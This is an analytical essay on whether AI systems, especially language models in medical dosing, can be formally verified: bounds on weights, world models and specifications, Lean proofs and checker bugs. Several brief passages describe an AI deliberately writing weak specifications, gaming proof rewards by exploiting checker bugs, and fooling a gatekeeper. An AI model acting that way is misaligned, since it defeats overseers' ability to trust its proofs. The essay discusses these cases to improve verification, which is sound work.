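Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the attention formula, removed the normalization layers and limited the weights throughout training. They trained models with 145 million weights, slightly larger than the smallest GPT-2, to predict text from the internet:

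| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest limits on the weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser limits | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Loosest limits | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4% |

The model with a bound of 10 got only about half as many tokens right as the baseline. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound is too large to be useful in a proof. It guarantees that the output changes by no more than 1 only if the input changes by at most 10^−264. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10^−45, so in practice the guarantee covers only the original prompt.

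The model is probably far less sensitive than that. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, and Newhouse and colleagues say their bounds may be loose. Better ways of calculating the bound could lower it a lot without changing the model, but it would have to fall by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁰ to be useful.

On easier tasks, constraining the bound reduced performance much less. A model with 2 million weights reached 60 percent accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2. Its loss was lower than a larger baseline's, though the baseline may not have been well tuned. On a simple image task, two networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 each scored about 45 percent. The network with the smaller bound was also harder to fool with small changes to the images.

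### Setting most weights to zero

Developers can also force most of a network's weights to be zero during training. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it easier to trace what the network does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared sparse and dense transformers that were about equally good at predicting text. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed everything the model didn't need. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in the dense ones. Deleting only this part from the full model badly damaged performance on the task, which suggests that the model relied on it.

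This comparison doesn't show the drawbacks of sparsity, because the two kinds of model had about the same loss. A fuller comparison would include how much larger a sparse model has to be, or how much more training it needs, to match a dense one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) says only that such models retain "some language modeling capability". It also finds that many of the remaining weights have a role that can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, where one weight can contribute to many behaviours.

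Sparse models might therefore suit compact proofs, since they have fewer unexplained numbers whose errors could combine. But a proof about the part of a model that does a task applies to the whole model only if it also bounds the effect of all the other parts, on every input the proof covers. The hospital could avoid this requirement by deleting the other parts, provided that the remaining circuit was accurate enough.

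### Do short proofs exist for capable models?

A proof can be far too long for a person to read and still be short enough for a computer. The number of operations in the 95.31 percent proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary and the square of the input length. If that pattern held for a vocabulary of 50,000 and inputs of 100 tokens, the proof would take roughly 10^19 operations, which one modern AI chip could do within days. Running the model on every input would take 10^470 runs. So proof length needn't be a problem if capable models have enough structure to exploit. But this calculation assumes a one-layer model that only picks the largest number.

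The best reason to expect such structure is that training selects networks that perform well, and something about their weights must make them do so. NP-completeness shows that some networks are probably very hard to verify, but trained networks aren't arbitrary. ARC makes a similar argument about a circuit that would be expected to output 1 half the time but does so 49 percent of the time. If the difference is too large to be chance, some structure must explain it. The small transformers modestly support this view, because all 151 learned the same basic algorithm from different random starting points.

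But an explanation of why a model usually works may not explain why it never fails. In ARC's example, only ten bits of the input affect the circuit, which by chance outputs 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can identify those ten bits, but someone still has to run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations to get the exact figure. If the dosing model stays below the ceiling partly because of many such accidents, a proof may have to check them one by one, and the twelve-question form has about 10^17 possible records.

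Unexplained errors are an even bigger problem for proofs. They may cancel out almost every time even if there is no short proof that they always do. This can happen even in random networks, so it isn't necessarily a sign of bad training. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for heuristic guarantees in such cases. ARC's conjecture, even if true for every network, implies that good estimates exist but not that proofs do.

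For language models trained in the ordinary way, good estimates of failure rates therefore seem more likely than short proofs that failures never happen. Developers have a better chance of finding a short proof if they choose the architecture and training to make it easier, but the Lipschitz results suggest that doing this could make a general-purpose model much less capable. A hospital might accept a less capable model if it only needs to read twelve answers and propose a dose, but a company selling a general chatbot probably wouldn't.

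## Can safe behaviour be specified precisely enough to prove?

Suppose the hospital had a perfect prover, which could settle any mathematical statement in a second. For records on the fixed form, the prover would return either a proof that the dosing model never exceeds the ceiling or a record that causes an overdose. It still couldn't settle whether the model ever harms a patient, because a prover needs a statement in a formal language and nobody has written one that defines harm to a patient.

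Better provers therefore can't bring forward a proof of something that people are unable to define. How much this matters depends on the property.

### From "answers in milligrams" to "does no harm"

In the table, x is a prompt from a permitted set, and R(x) is the model's response when it always outputs the most likely token. Each statement must hold for every x in the set.

| Requirement | Statement | What it misses |
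|---|---|---|
| The format is right | R(x) is a whole number from 0 to 9999 followed by "mg" | A deadly number in the right format |
| Listed strings never appear | No string on the list occurs anywhere in R(x) | The same content in other words |
| Code has the right types | The compiler's type rules accept R(x) | Code that calculates the wrong dose |
| The dose is in range | 0 ≤ dose(R(x)) ≤ ceiling(weight(x), kidney(x)) | Mistakes in the record or the rulebook |
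| The answer is true | Every claim in R(x) matches the facts | A definition of "claim" and a list of the facts |
| The answer does no harm | Nobody is worse off because of R(x) | A definition of "worse off" and "because of" |

The first four statements concern only the model's input and output text. A short program can check any of them for a single response, though proving them for every prompt is as hard as any other proof about the weights. They also rule out less than they seem to. A hospital might ban the word "penicillin" from answers about patients who are allergic to it, but the model could still recommend amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. A program with no type errors can still multiply every dose by ten, because the result is a number.

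The last two rows only look formal. To prove that an answer is true, the hospital would need a rule for extracting claims from sentences and a formal description of whatever the claims are about. It could instead prove something weaker, such as that the answer lists exactly the allergies in the record. But if the record were empty because nobody had asked the patient, an answer of "no known allergies" would still pass. Another idea is to forbid only what the model believes to be false or harmful. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider this for harmful advice, but point out that it requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a system whose workings are hidden.

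Harm is even harder to specify. Suppose an antibiotic damages the kidneys of one patient in 1,000, while the infection kills one in ten untreated patients. A rule against ever harming anyone would forbid the drug, while a rule about average outcomes would allow it but would also let a model sacrifice one patient for a slightly larger benefit to others. Any definition must also specify whether to compare the treatment with no drug, the usual drug or the best one available. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of harm and causation, but say that neither is easy to formalise in general and that people disagree about borderline cases.

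The hospital could use something measurable instead, such as the number of adverse reactions that staff report. But this number also falls if patients get no treatment or if staff stop filing reports. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A system that is better at planning is more likely to find such loopholes, so it needs a more accurate specification.

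A whole system can sometimes be easier to specify than one of its parts. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are pedestrians, but engineers can formalise the requirement that a car doesn't hit anyone. Similarly, a hospital can set a limit on how much of a drug builds up in a patient's body, even though nobody can specify the correct reading of a doctor's free-text notes. Both requirements are about the world outside the model, so proving that a system meets them requires a formal description of that world.

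### A guarantee with three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the system meets the specification or has at most a certain probability of violating it. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so the AI can be as hard to understand as today's language models. Most versions therefore aim to verify the outputs or the surrounding system, and need no proof about the AI's weights.

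A pump that gives a drug every eight hours is a simple example. Suppose a verified program limits each dose to 80 milligrams, whatever the language model proposes. The world model is that at least half of the drug leaves the body between doses. If A is the amount in the body just after one dose, the amount just after the next is at most

A/2 + 80

The specification is that the amount never exceeds 160 milligrams. If the amount A is at most 160, the next amount is at most 80 + 80 = 160, so a patient who starts at or below the limit never exceeds it.

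The full conclusion, with its assumptions, is that the patient never has more than 160 milligrams of the drug in the body if the patient starts below that limit, at least half of the drug leaves between doses, the pump delivers the dose the program sets, and nobody gives the drug by another route. If the patient's kidneys begin to fail and 80 percent of the drug remains by the next dose, the amount can climb towards 400 milligrams. The proof would still be correct but would no longer apply to this patient.

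A more cautious world model could allow for failing kidneys. If up to 80 percent of the drug might remain, the pump can keep the amount below 160 milligrams only by limiting doses to 32 milligrams. If up to 90 percent might remain, the limit falls to 16, which could be too little to treat the infection. A world model that allows for more possibilities is more likely to be true, but it restricts what the system can do, which can make the system less useful.

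Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low grades | Middle grades | Top grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a black-box simulator | Models of cause and effect, with or without a full audit by experts | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics, or a requirement that holds in every possible world |
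| Specification (0–7) | Human judges, or ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | Everything that humans might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | Ad hoc or standard tests | Automated searches for failures | A sound limit on the probability of failure, ideally with a proof that people can read |

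They think strong guarantees need a verifier of at least grade 8, which can calculate how much it has left unchecked after a limited time. On these scales, a proof that the dosing model never recommends a dose above the ceiling would probably get a 5 for its world model, because the proof holds whatever the world is like. Its verifier would get a 9, but its specification only a 3. A guarantee can therefore get a high grade for its world model just because it makes no claims about the outside world.

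A specification that uses a neural network has a different weakness, because the network can be wrong. If a network is used to detect whether a patient is in pain, the proof can only show that the network won't classify the patient as in pain, even though the patient may be.

The applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest vary just as much. One is translating programs from the language C into Rust, where the specification is that both programs behave the same and the new one lacks certain security flaws. A programmer could start formalising this today. Another is a medical system that must "precisely diagnose diseases" and recommend effective treatment, with a world model of the human body. This requirement describes what people want from a doctor, and most of the work would be turning it into a formal specification.

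### When the world model might be wrong

A simple formula shows how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that within the model the system meets its specification for n steps. Then, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

A ten-day treatment with a dose every eight hours has 30 steps. If patients clear the drug too slowly in at most one interval out of 1,000, the guarantee for the whole treatment is 0.999^30, or about 97 percent. Raising it to 99.99 percent would require an ε of about one in 300,000. To show this by the 3/n rule, the hospital would have to observe about 900,000 independent intervals without an exception, and intervals from the same patient are not independent.

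So the hospital still needs tests, but they measure how people's bodies clear the drug instead of how the language model behaves. The hospital can reuse these measurements when it replaces the model, which it can't do with the old model's test record.

### Nobody has the rules for a human body

Sceptics doubt that anyone can build world models for the dangers that matter most. Biologists have no set of rules for calculating everything a drug does to a person. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell. A human cell is much more complex, and a human body has about 36 trillion of them. Even with perfect rules, a simulation would need data about the patient's initial state. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, takes up 1.4 petabytes, and a map of the whole brain would need about a million times as much.

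Omohundro replies that physicists already know the fundamental laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have precise models of things like bearings, fluids and circuits. He also argues that a proof doesn't need a simulation. A weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k has energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where v is its speed and x its distance from the resting point. The energy never changes, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight bounces. Nobody has to calculate its path.

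The pump proof works the same way. It needs no data about cells, only a limit on how much of the drug remains after eight hours. This is possible because the drug's total amount follows a simple rule, but nobody knows a similar rule to show that a new drug won't cause an allergic reaction or interfere with another medicine. The laws of physics hardly help to find one, and scientists usually rely on experiments to discover which simpler rules hold at larger scales. Omohundro's reply is convincing for machines that engineers design to be predictable, but much less so for patients.

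### DNA that is "safe", and DNA on a list

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof about the real world shifts the difficulty to building the world model. His example was Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine, which would require a proof of safety for each sequence. The proof may be easy once someone has a model that predicts what any sequence does to people, but almost all of the science is in building that model.

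Omohundro answers that he never proposed an automatic test for harmless DNA. Experts, such as a biosafety board, would approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the machine would refuse all others. The property to prove is then

if the machine makes sequence s, the board has signed s

This needs no biology, but it does require a verified machine, and someone must make sure that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. Omohundro wants sensors that erase the machine's secret keys if anybody tampers with it.

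Both are right, but about different properties. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a modest version, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also list a more ambitious one, in which an AI system uses a world model relating molecular structure to disease to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully to the second. The signed list avoids the objection by requiring sequences to be "approved" rather than "harmless", so the guarantee is only as good as the board's judgement. A machine restricted to that list could still be a large improvement on one that makes any sequence ordered.

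The same problem affects software. Programmers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, because the statement is only about that program. But to prove that it never triggers an unknown fault in someone else's server, they would need a model of every server it might contact.

### What cryptographers assume

Cryptography shows that conditional proofs can be valuable. A typical security proof shows that anyone who breaks a scheme could solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Omohundro points out that cryptographers have based many schemes on the single assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. He suggests that safety proofs should likewise rely on a few standard assumptions that many people have tested.

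The comparison also supports the sceptics. A proof that treats encryption as a mathematical function, without including timing, doesn't cover an attacker who measures how long the computer takes. Medicine also can't be reduced to one well-known assumption. If a hospital's world model had 1,000 independent assumptions, each 99.9 percent likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be 37 percent.

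Engineers compensate for imperfect models by adding safety margins. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, according to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. But the rules for building bridges are written for engineers who want the bridge to stand. An AI system with the goal of making it fall could follow every written rule and look for a weakness that none of them covers, and a proof that the design follows the rules wouldn't reveal that weakness.

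Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and outsiders can challenge them. This is true, but a test in a real hospital automatically includes biology that nobody has thought of, whereas a proof omits it. Relying on the test still means assuming that future patients will resemble past ones, but for a new drug that is often easier to defend than the assumption that the model left out nothing important.

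They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate world model. Accurate world models must therefore be possible by the time such systems exist. But the world model might exist only in the system's weights, where no expert could audit it. A verifier also has to rule out every harmful plan, whereas an attacker needs to predict the results of only one.

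### What impossibility theorems rule out

Another argument for pessimism is Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as "never outputs 500". If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can always predict whether a program will output 500. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden, then outputs 500 if P stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether a program outputs 500 could therefore predict whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

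Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program, such as the three-case proof for the ten-line dose limit. The theorem doesn't cover a language model with a limit on the length of its prompts and responses, because the model always stops and has a finite number of possible prompts, which a computer could in principle run through. The theorem becomes relevant when a model writes programs for a computer to run, or works in a loop with unlimited memory.

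*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads programs from an AI assistant and decides which may run. It must back every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a prohibition such as "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens, but no sound set of rules can approve every program that obeys the prohibition. For two other requirements, the gatekeeper can't confirm every violation or every case of compliance: a program's published report must not depend on a secret, and a program must eventually answer every request. In the second case, running a program without getting an answer doesn't prove a violation, because the program might just be slow.

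One example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century. Another program searches for evidence that the gatekeeper's own rules approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Sound rules can never approve this program, because it would then open the safe. It therefore never finds that evidence and never opens the safe, so the rules fail to approve a safe program.

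The hospital can do without either program. If it accepts only dosing programs that come with a proof, it will refuse some safe ones, but it won't run an unsafe one as long as the checker is sound. Pérez-Acle makes the same point about existing tools such as the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel. The gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse.

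A time limit makes the question answerable, since the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs, namely those that obtain its verdict and then do the opposite. Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 percent were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe one. That result may not hold for programs from an AI system that is trying to fool the gatekeeper, because those programs wouldn't be random.

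According to Pérez-Acle, others have derived related limits for self-improving systems from the halting problem. Whether these limits matter again depends on whether a guarantee has to cover every possible program. A developer could require each new version of a system to come with a proof that it meets the specification and keeps the same check for its successors. The system might have to give up some safe improvements for lack of a proof, but this wouldn't let an unsafe version through.

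These results don't rule out verifying a particular language model. They also assume that the hardest part, defining harm, is already done. In Pérez-Acle's model, for example, the forbidden operation is a specified event, so the gatekeeper never has to determine what counts as harm.

### Who would check an AI-written specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also help write specifications by proposing them, criticising them, and finding cases in which two candidates differ. Suppose one AI system proposes "no single dose above 80 milligrams" and another proposes "no more than 160 milligrams in 24 hours". A search would quickly find that three doses of 80 milligrams in a day satisfy the first rule but break the second. A pharmacist could then decide which rule is right for the patient without reading formal logic.

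This would make checking much faster. If the search produced 10,000 such cases and each took a minute to judge, one pharmacist could judge them all in about four weeks of full-time work. Each decision would also apply to many similar patients if the resulting rule was general enough.

But comparing candidates only reveals where they disagree. If every candidate leaves out another medicine that slows the kidneys, the search will never produce a case that involves it. Candidates from the same language model are especially likely to share an omission. A model could also deliberately write a specification slightly too weak to rule out a dangerous program, and the proof checker would accept a proof that the program meets it.

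The people who approve a specification therefore need their own sources of difficult cases, such as past accidents and patients with unusual combinations of illnesses. They also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally settle this by collective deliberation. An AI system can calculate that a lower dose limit would prevent two overdoses a year and leave thirty infections undertreated, but someone still has to choose the limit.

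## Will AI systems that write proofs bring the date forward?

AI systems now write some proofs far faster than people can. This is the best reason to think that verified AI could arrive sooner than the slow progress of neural-network verifiers suggests. So far, the speed has mostly helped with proofs about mathematical theorems and ordinary programs, and much of it may not carry over to proofs about a language model's weights.

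### Half a person-day for every line

The usual example of how much work a proof used to take is seL4, the core of an operating system. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and that proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a person-day of work for every line of code. Kleppmann, a computer scientist, guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

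Most companies therefore had a good reason not to verify their software. The bugs in a typical program cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs. Proving all of Linux's roughly 40 million lines of code correct would take some 90,000 person-years at seL4's rate.

### A prover that nobody has to trust

In the proof assistant Lean, the earlier ten-line dosing program and its specification look like this:

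```
def cap (dose limit : Int) : Int :=
  if dose < 0 then 0
  else if dose > limit then limit
  else dose

theorem cap_safe (dose limit : Int) (h : 0 ≤ limit) :
    0 ≤ cap dose limit ∧ cap dose limit ≤ limit := by
  sorry
```

The first four lines are the program. The theorem is that if the limit is at least 0, the result lies between 0 and the limit. "Sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which the language model must supply.

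The model writes a proof attempt and Lean checks it. Suppose the attempt covers negative doses and doses above the limit but omits those in between. Lean rejects it and prints what is left to prove: if a dose is at least 0 and no larger than the limit, the result is too. The model adds the missing case, and Lean accepts the proof. A harder program might need dozens of rounds, in which the model also searches Lean's library, mathlib, for theorems it can use.

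A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof the same way whoever wrote it. As long as the kernel is sound, it will reject a false proof, even one produced by guesswork or designed to get past the check. Kleppmann considers writing proof scripts one of the best uses of language models because a model that hallucinates a proof only has to try again.

The hospital could therefore accept a proof from a supplier it doesn't trust. It would still have to check that the supplier hadn't changed the lines above the placeholder, for instance by making `cap` always return 0.

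### From 20 years to 11 days

This loop already works very well on the standard tests. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT thesis supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) gave models 423 specifications in Lean and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program meets the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95 percent, using up to 50 calls to the model per task. Much of the gain came from letting models search mathlib and try again, and they solved more when they had more attempts. Yao concludes that the field needs harder tests taken from modern code. The tests also leave out one of the most difficult jobs, writing the specifications, which people had already done.

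Smaller companies are also building AI systems that can write proofs. Mistral's Leanstral 1.5, which anyone can download, solves 587 of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*. In a trial on 57 open-source projects, it found five previously unreported bugs.

The biggest successes are in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the milestones in autoformalization. Hales led the project that wrote a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. That project took as much labour as seL4.

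| Proof | Written by | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | People | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Kepler conjecture | People | 500,000 | 20 person-years |
| Large parts of a topology textbook | AI | 130,000 | Two weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI | 13 million | 11 days |
| Riemann Hypothesis | AI, directed by a mathematician | 17 million | About six weeks, including finding the proof |

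Line counts overstate how productive the AI systems are, because their proofs are long-winded. Pruning cut one AI-written proof about spheres in 24 dimensions from 500,000 lines to about 200,000. But even if 95 percent of the Fermat proof were padding, the rest would be longer than the Kepler proof.

Mathematicians already knew how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so the AI systems had a proof to translate. The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, had no accepted proof until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one on 20 November 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he directed the search, that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages, and that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. Other people could still confirm the result within a day, because they only had to read the statement and run the proof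 checkers.

OpenAI's October 2026 release is larger but more uneven. The company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, most of which took about three hours of heavy computing each (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). The next day, it withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised fourteen others (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalization. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had one, as you would expect if Lean catches this kind of mistake.

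AI systems do not yet seem to have written a proof about an existing program as large as Linux. The evidence that they could comes mostly from mathematics, where definitions are cleaner and change much less often.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Here is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean:

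```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

It looks right, but in Lean the natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false.

Nobody could prove this version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. It is harder to notice when a correct proof establishes less than the paper claims. About 290 of OpenAI's results came with Lean code, and according to the Xena post, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who read only "checked in Lean" would have had the wrong idea about 13 percent of these results.

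Checking the statement can itself be a large job. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. One person who wrote about the proof hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

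That reasoning is fair for a deep theorem, because a mistake in the definitions would probably make the theorem false. It doesn't work for a safety specification, because a mistake there often makes the specification weaker and so easier to prove. If the hospital's supplier forgot to include kidney function in the ceiling, the proof would be easier.

A proof can also miss the part of a program that has the bug. The file compression program lean-zip has proofs that cover compression and decompression. *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes a 156-byte file that crashes it because the file's header gives the size of its contents as several exabytes. The bug was in the code that reads the header, and the proofs didn't cover that code. Similarly, a dosing program whose arithmetic has been proved correct could still misread the patient's weight.

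### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program too, and in 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel let it accept a false proof. Someone used the bug to build a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Reviewers who read the proof noticed the trick, but it would have been harder to find in 17 million lines.

Other tools have the same weakness. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that an AI model trained for hacking found confirmed soundness bugs in four of five popular verification tools: z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus. It found none in the fifth, ACL2. AI systems that are good at writing proofs are therefore also good at finding ways to fool the checker. If a developer rewards a model in training for every proof that passes, the model gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for a real proof.

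The check of the Riemann proof shows how to guard against this. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four steps. The statement of the hypothesis came from mathlib, where experts had already examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly mathlib's statement. Finally, several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, verified an exported copy of the proof that contained no code to run. The copy was needed because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious file could tamper with the computer that checks it.

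Two of those checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory. The joint statement also lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had passed the proof, but a Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), says the kernel was still rechecking the full export on 22 November. The other checks had found no errors.

If a hospital used several checkers in this way, the remaining risk from checker bugs would be tiny compared with the risk of a wrong specification. The extra checkers add little work because people can reuse them for every proof, whereas a specification needs new work for each application.

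### Four forecasts, none about weights

In June 2026, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made the boldest forecast with a specific deadline. He gave each of three results a more than 80 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027: correctness proofs for clang and gcc, the main compilers for the language C; a proof that Linux has no memory errors; and a proof of a whole chip inside a major hardware company. These figures imply a more than 40 percent chance of all three, however the results are correlated, because the chances of failure add up to less than 60 percent.

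All three would be verified infrastructure far beyond what exists. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, handles only a subset of C. It also mentions a compilation error in an earlier version of Linux that could have let attackers gain extra privileges.

A rough calculation shows why the Linux forecast isn't absurd. At seL4's 23 lines of proof per line of code, a full correctness proof for 40 million lines would need about 920 million lines. The system that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem wrote 1.2 million lines a day, so it would need a little over two years at that rate. Ruling out memory errors requires much less than proving full correctness, and a company could run more machines. But that system started from an existing proof of a true theorem. Linux almost certainly contains memory errors, which someone would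 have to find and fix before anyone could prove there are none, while thousands of people keep changing the code. An 80% chance by the end of 2027 still seems high.

Irving's caveat about specifications written by AI systems affects his three results differently. "No memory errors" is a short rule that people can agree on without knowing everything Linux is for. A correctness proof for gcc needs a formal description of the C language and of every type of chip that gcc supports. If an AI system writes those descriptions, the proof could be finished on time but apply to a slightly different language from the one programmers use.

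People who work on verification disagree about how serious an obstacle specification is. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to have AI systems write verified replacements for popular software, because much of what the software should do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports, or nowhere. A commenter replies that specification is easy if you choose the right boundary. Nobody can write down everything Linux should do, but "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it" is one sentence. Both points could apply to a hospital, where a dose limit is easy to specify but the full behaviour of a twenty-year-old records system is not.

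Kleppmann made a less precise forecast in December 2025. He expects AI systems to write proofs without expert guidance "in the next few years" and formal verification to go mainstream "in the foreseeable future". He suspects culture will soon be the limiting factor, because engineers will have to realise the tools have become practical.

Traders in a prediction market based on Kleppmann's post were much more pessimistic, but they were betting on a different question. Manifold's *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?* stood at 17 percent in May 2026, after ten people had traded with play money. It resolves to "yes" only if a language made mainly for verification, such as Lean, enters the top ten of the TIOBE index, which ranks programming languages by how often web pages mention them. If AI systems write all the proofs, people may have little reason to write about Lean,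 so the market could resolve to "no" even if Kleppmann is right.

Forecasters were more confident about autoformalization. In November 2025, 128 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* gave a median probability of 85 percent that an AI system will be able to formalize arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature before 2030. The probability should be higher now, because that forecast came before the Fermat proof and before Axiom's agents turned the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a huge reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). Formalizing quickly also has risks. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

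### What carries over to language models

Using more computing power works so well for software proofs because of how people write programs. Programmers usually have a reason to think their code works, and a proof is mostly that reason written out in detail. They also divide programs into parts with separate jobs, so AI systems can prove thousands of small facts at the same time and combine them.

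Nobody had a reason of this kind for any particular weight in a language model, because the weights were found by training. Whether short proofs about them exist is still an open question. If they don't, a faster prover can't find one. If the only way to prove that the dosing model never exceeds the ceiling were to check all 1.7 × 10^17 records on the twelve-question form one by one, the proof would be ten billion times as long as the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, even with a single line for each record.

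AI provers can still help with the weights indirectly. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues depended on a general argument about the architecture. Finding better arguments of this kind, such as a tighter limit on what an attention layer can do, is ordinary mathematics, and AI systems have become very good at that. They can also help write verifiers, as they did with Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition.

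AI systems could also make verifiers more trustworthy. They could rewrite a verifier so that it produces a proof that Lean can check, or prove that the verifier itself is sound, including its rounding. The hospital would then no longer have to trust a complicated program. This would stop tools from approving the wrong network, but it wouldn't tighten a vacuous bound.

The gains are largest for proof-checked outputs. To show that one proposed dose is below the ceiling for one patient, the model only has to look up a rule and do some arithmetic. The proof is a few lines long, however many weights the model has. Easier proof-writing also helps Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace models with proved programs, though only for tasks that an ordinary program can do.

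Forecasts for verified infrastructure or proof-checked outputs should be years earlier than they would have been in 2024, but forecasts for proofs about the weights should shift much less. The main reason to shift them at all is that AI systems might discover better methods.

### Could automated research do the rest?

A more ambitious argument is that even if today's provers can't verify a language model, AI systems may soon do AI research and get through decades of work in a few years.

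The evidence for rapid progress is strong. Yao cites estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a person, has doubled every four to seven months. It reached about fourteen hours for the leading models in spring 2026. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so a task that takes a person one year is 7.2 doublings away. If the trend continued, AI agents would reach a 50% success rate on such tasks sometime between autumn 2028 and summer 2030.

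This extrapolates over a factor of more than 140, and nobody knows whether the trend will hold that long. The tasks used to measure the trend also have clear goals and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded, and much research lacks both.

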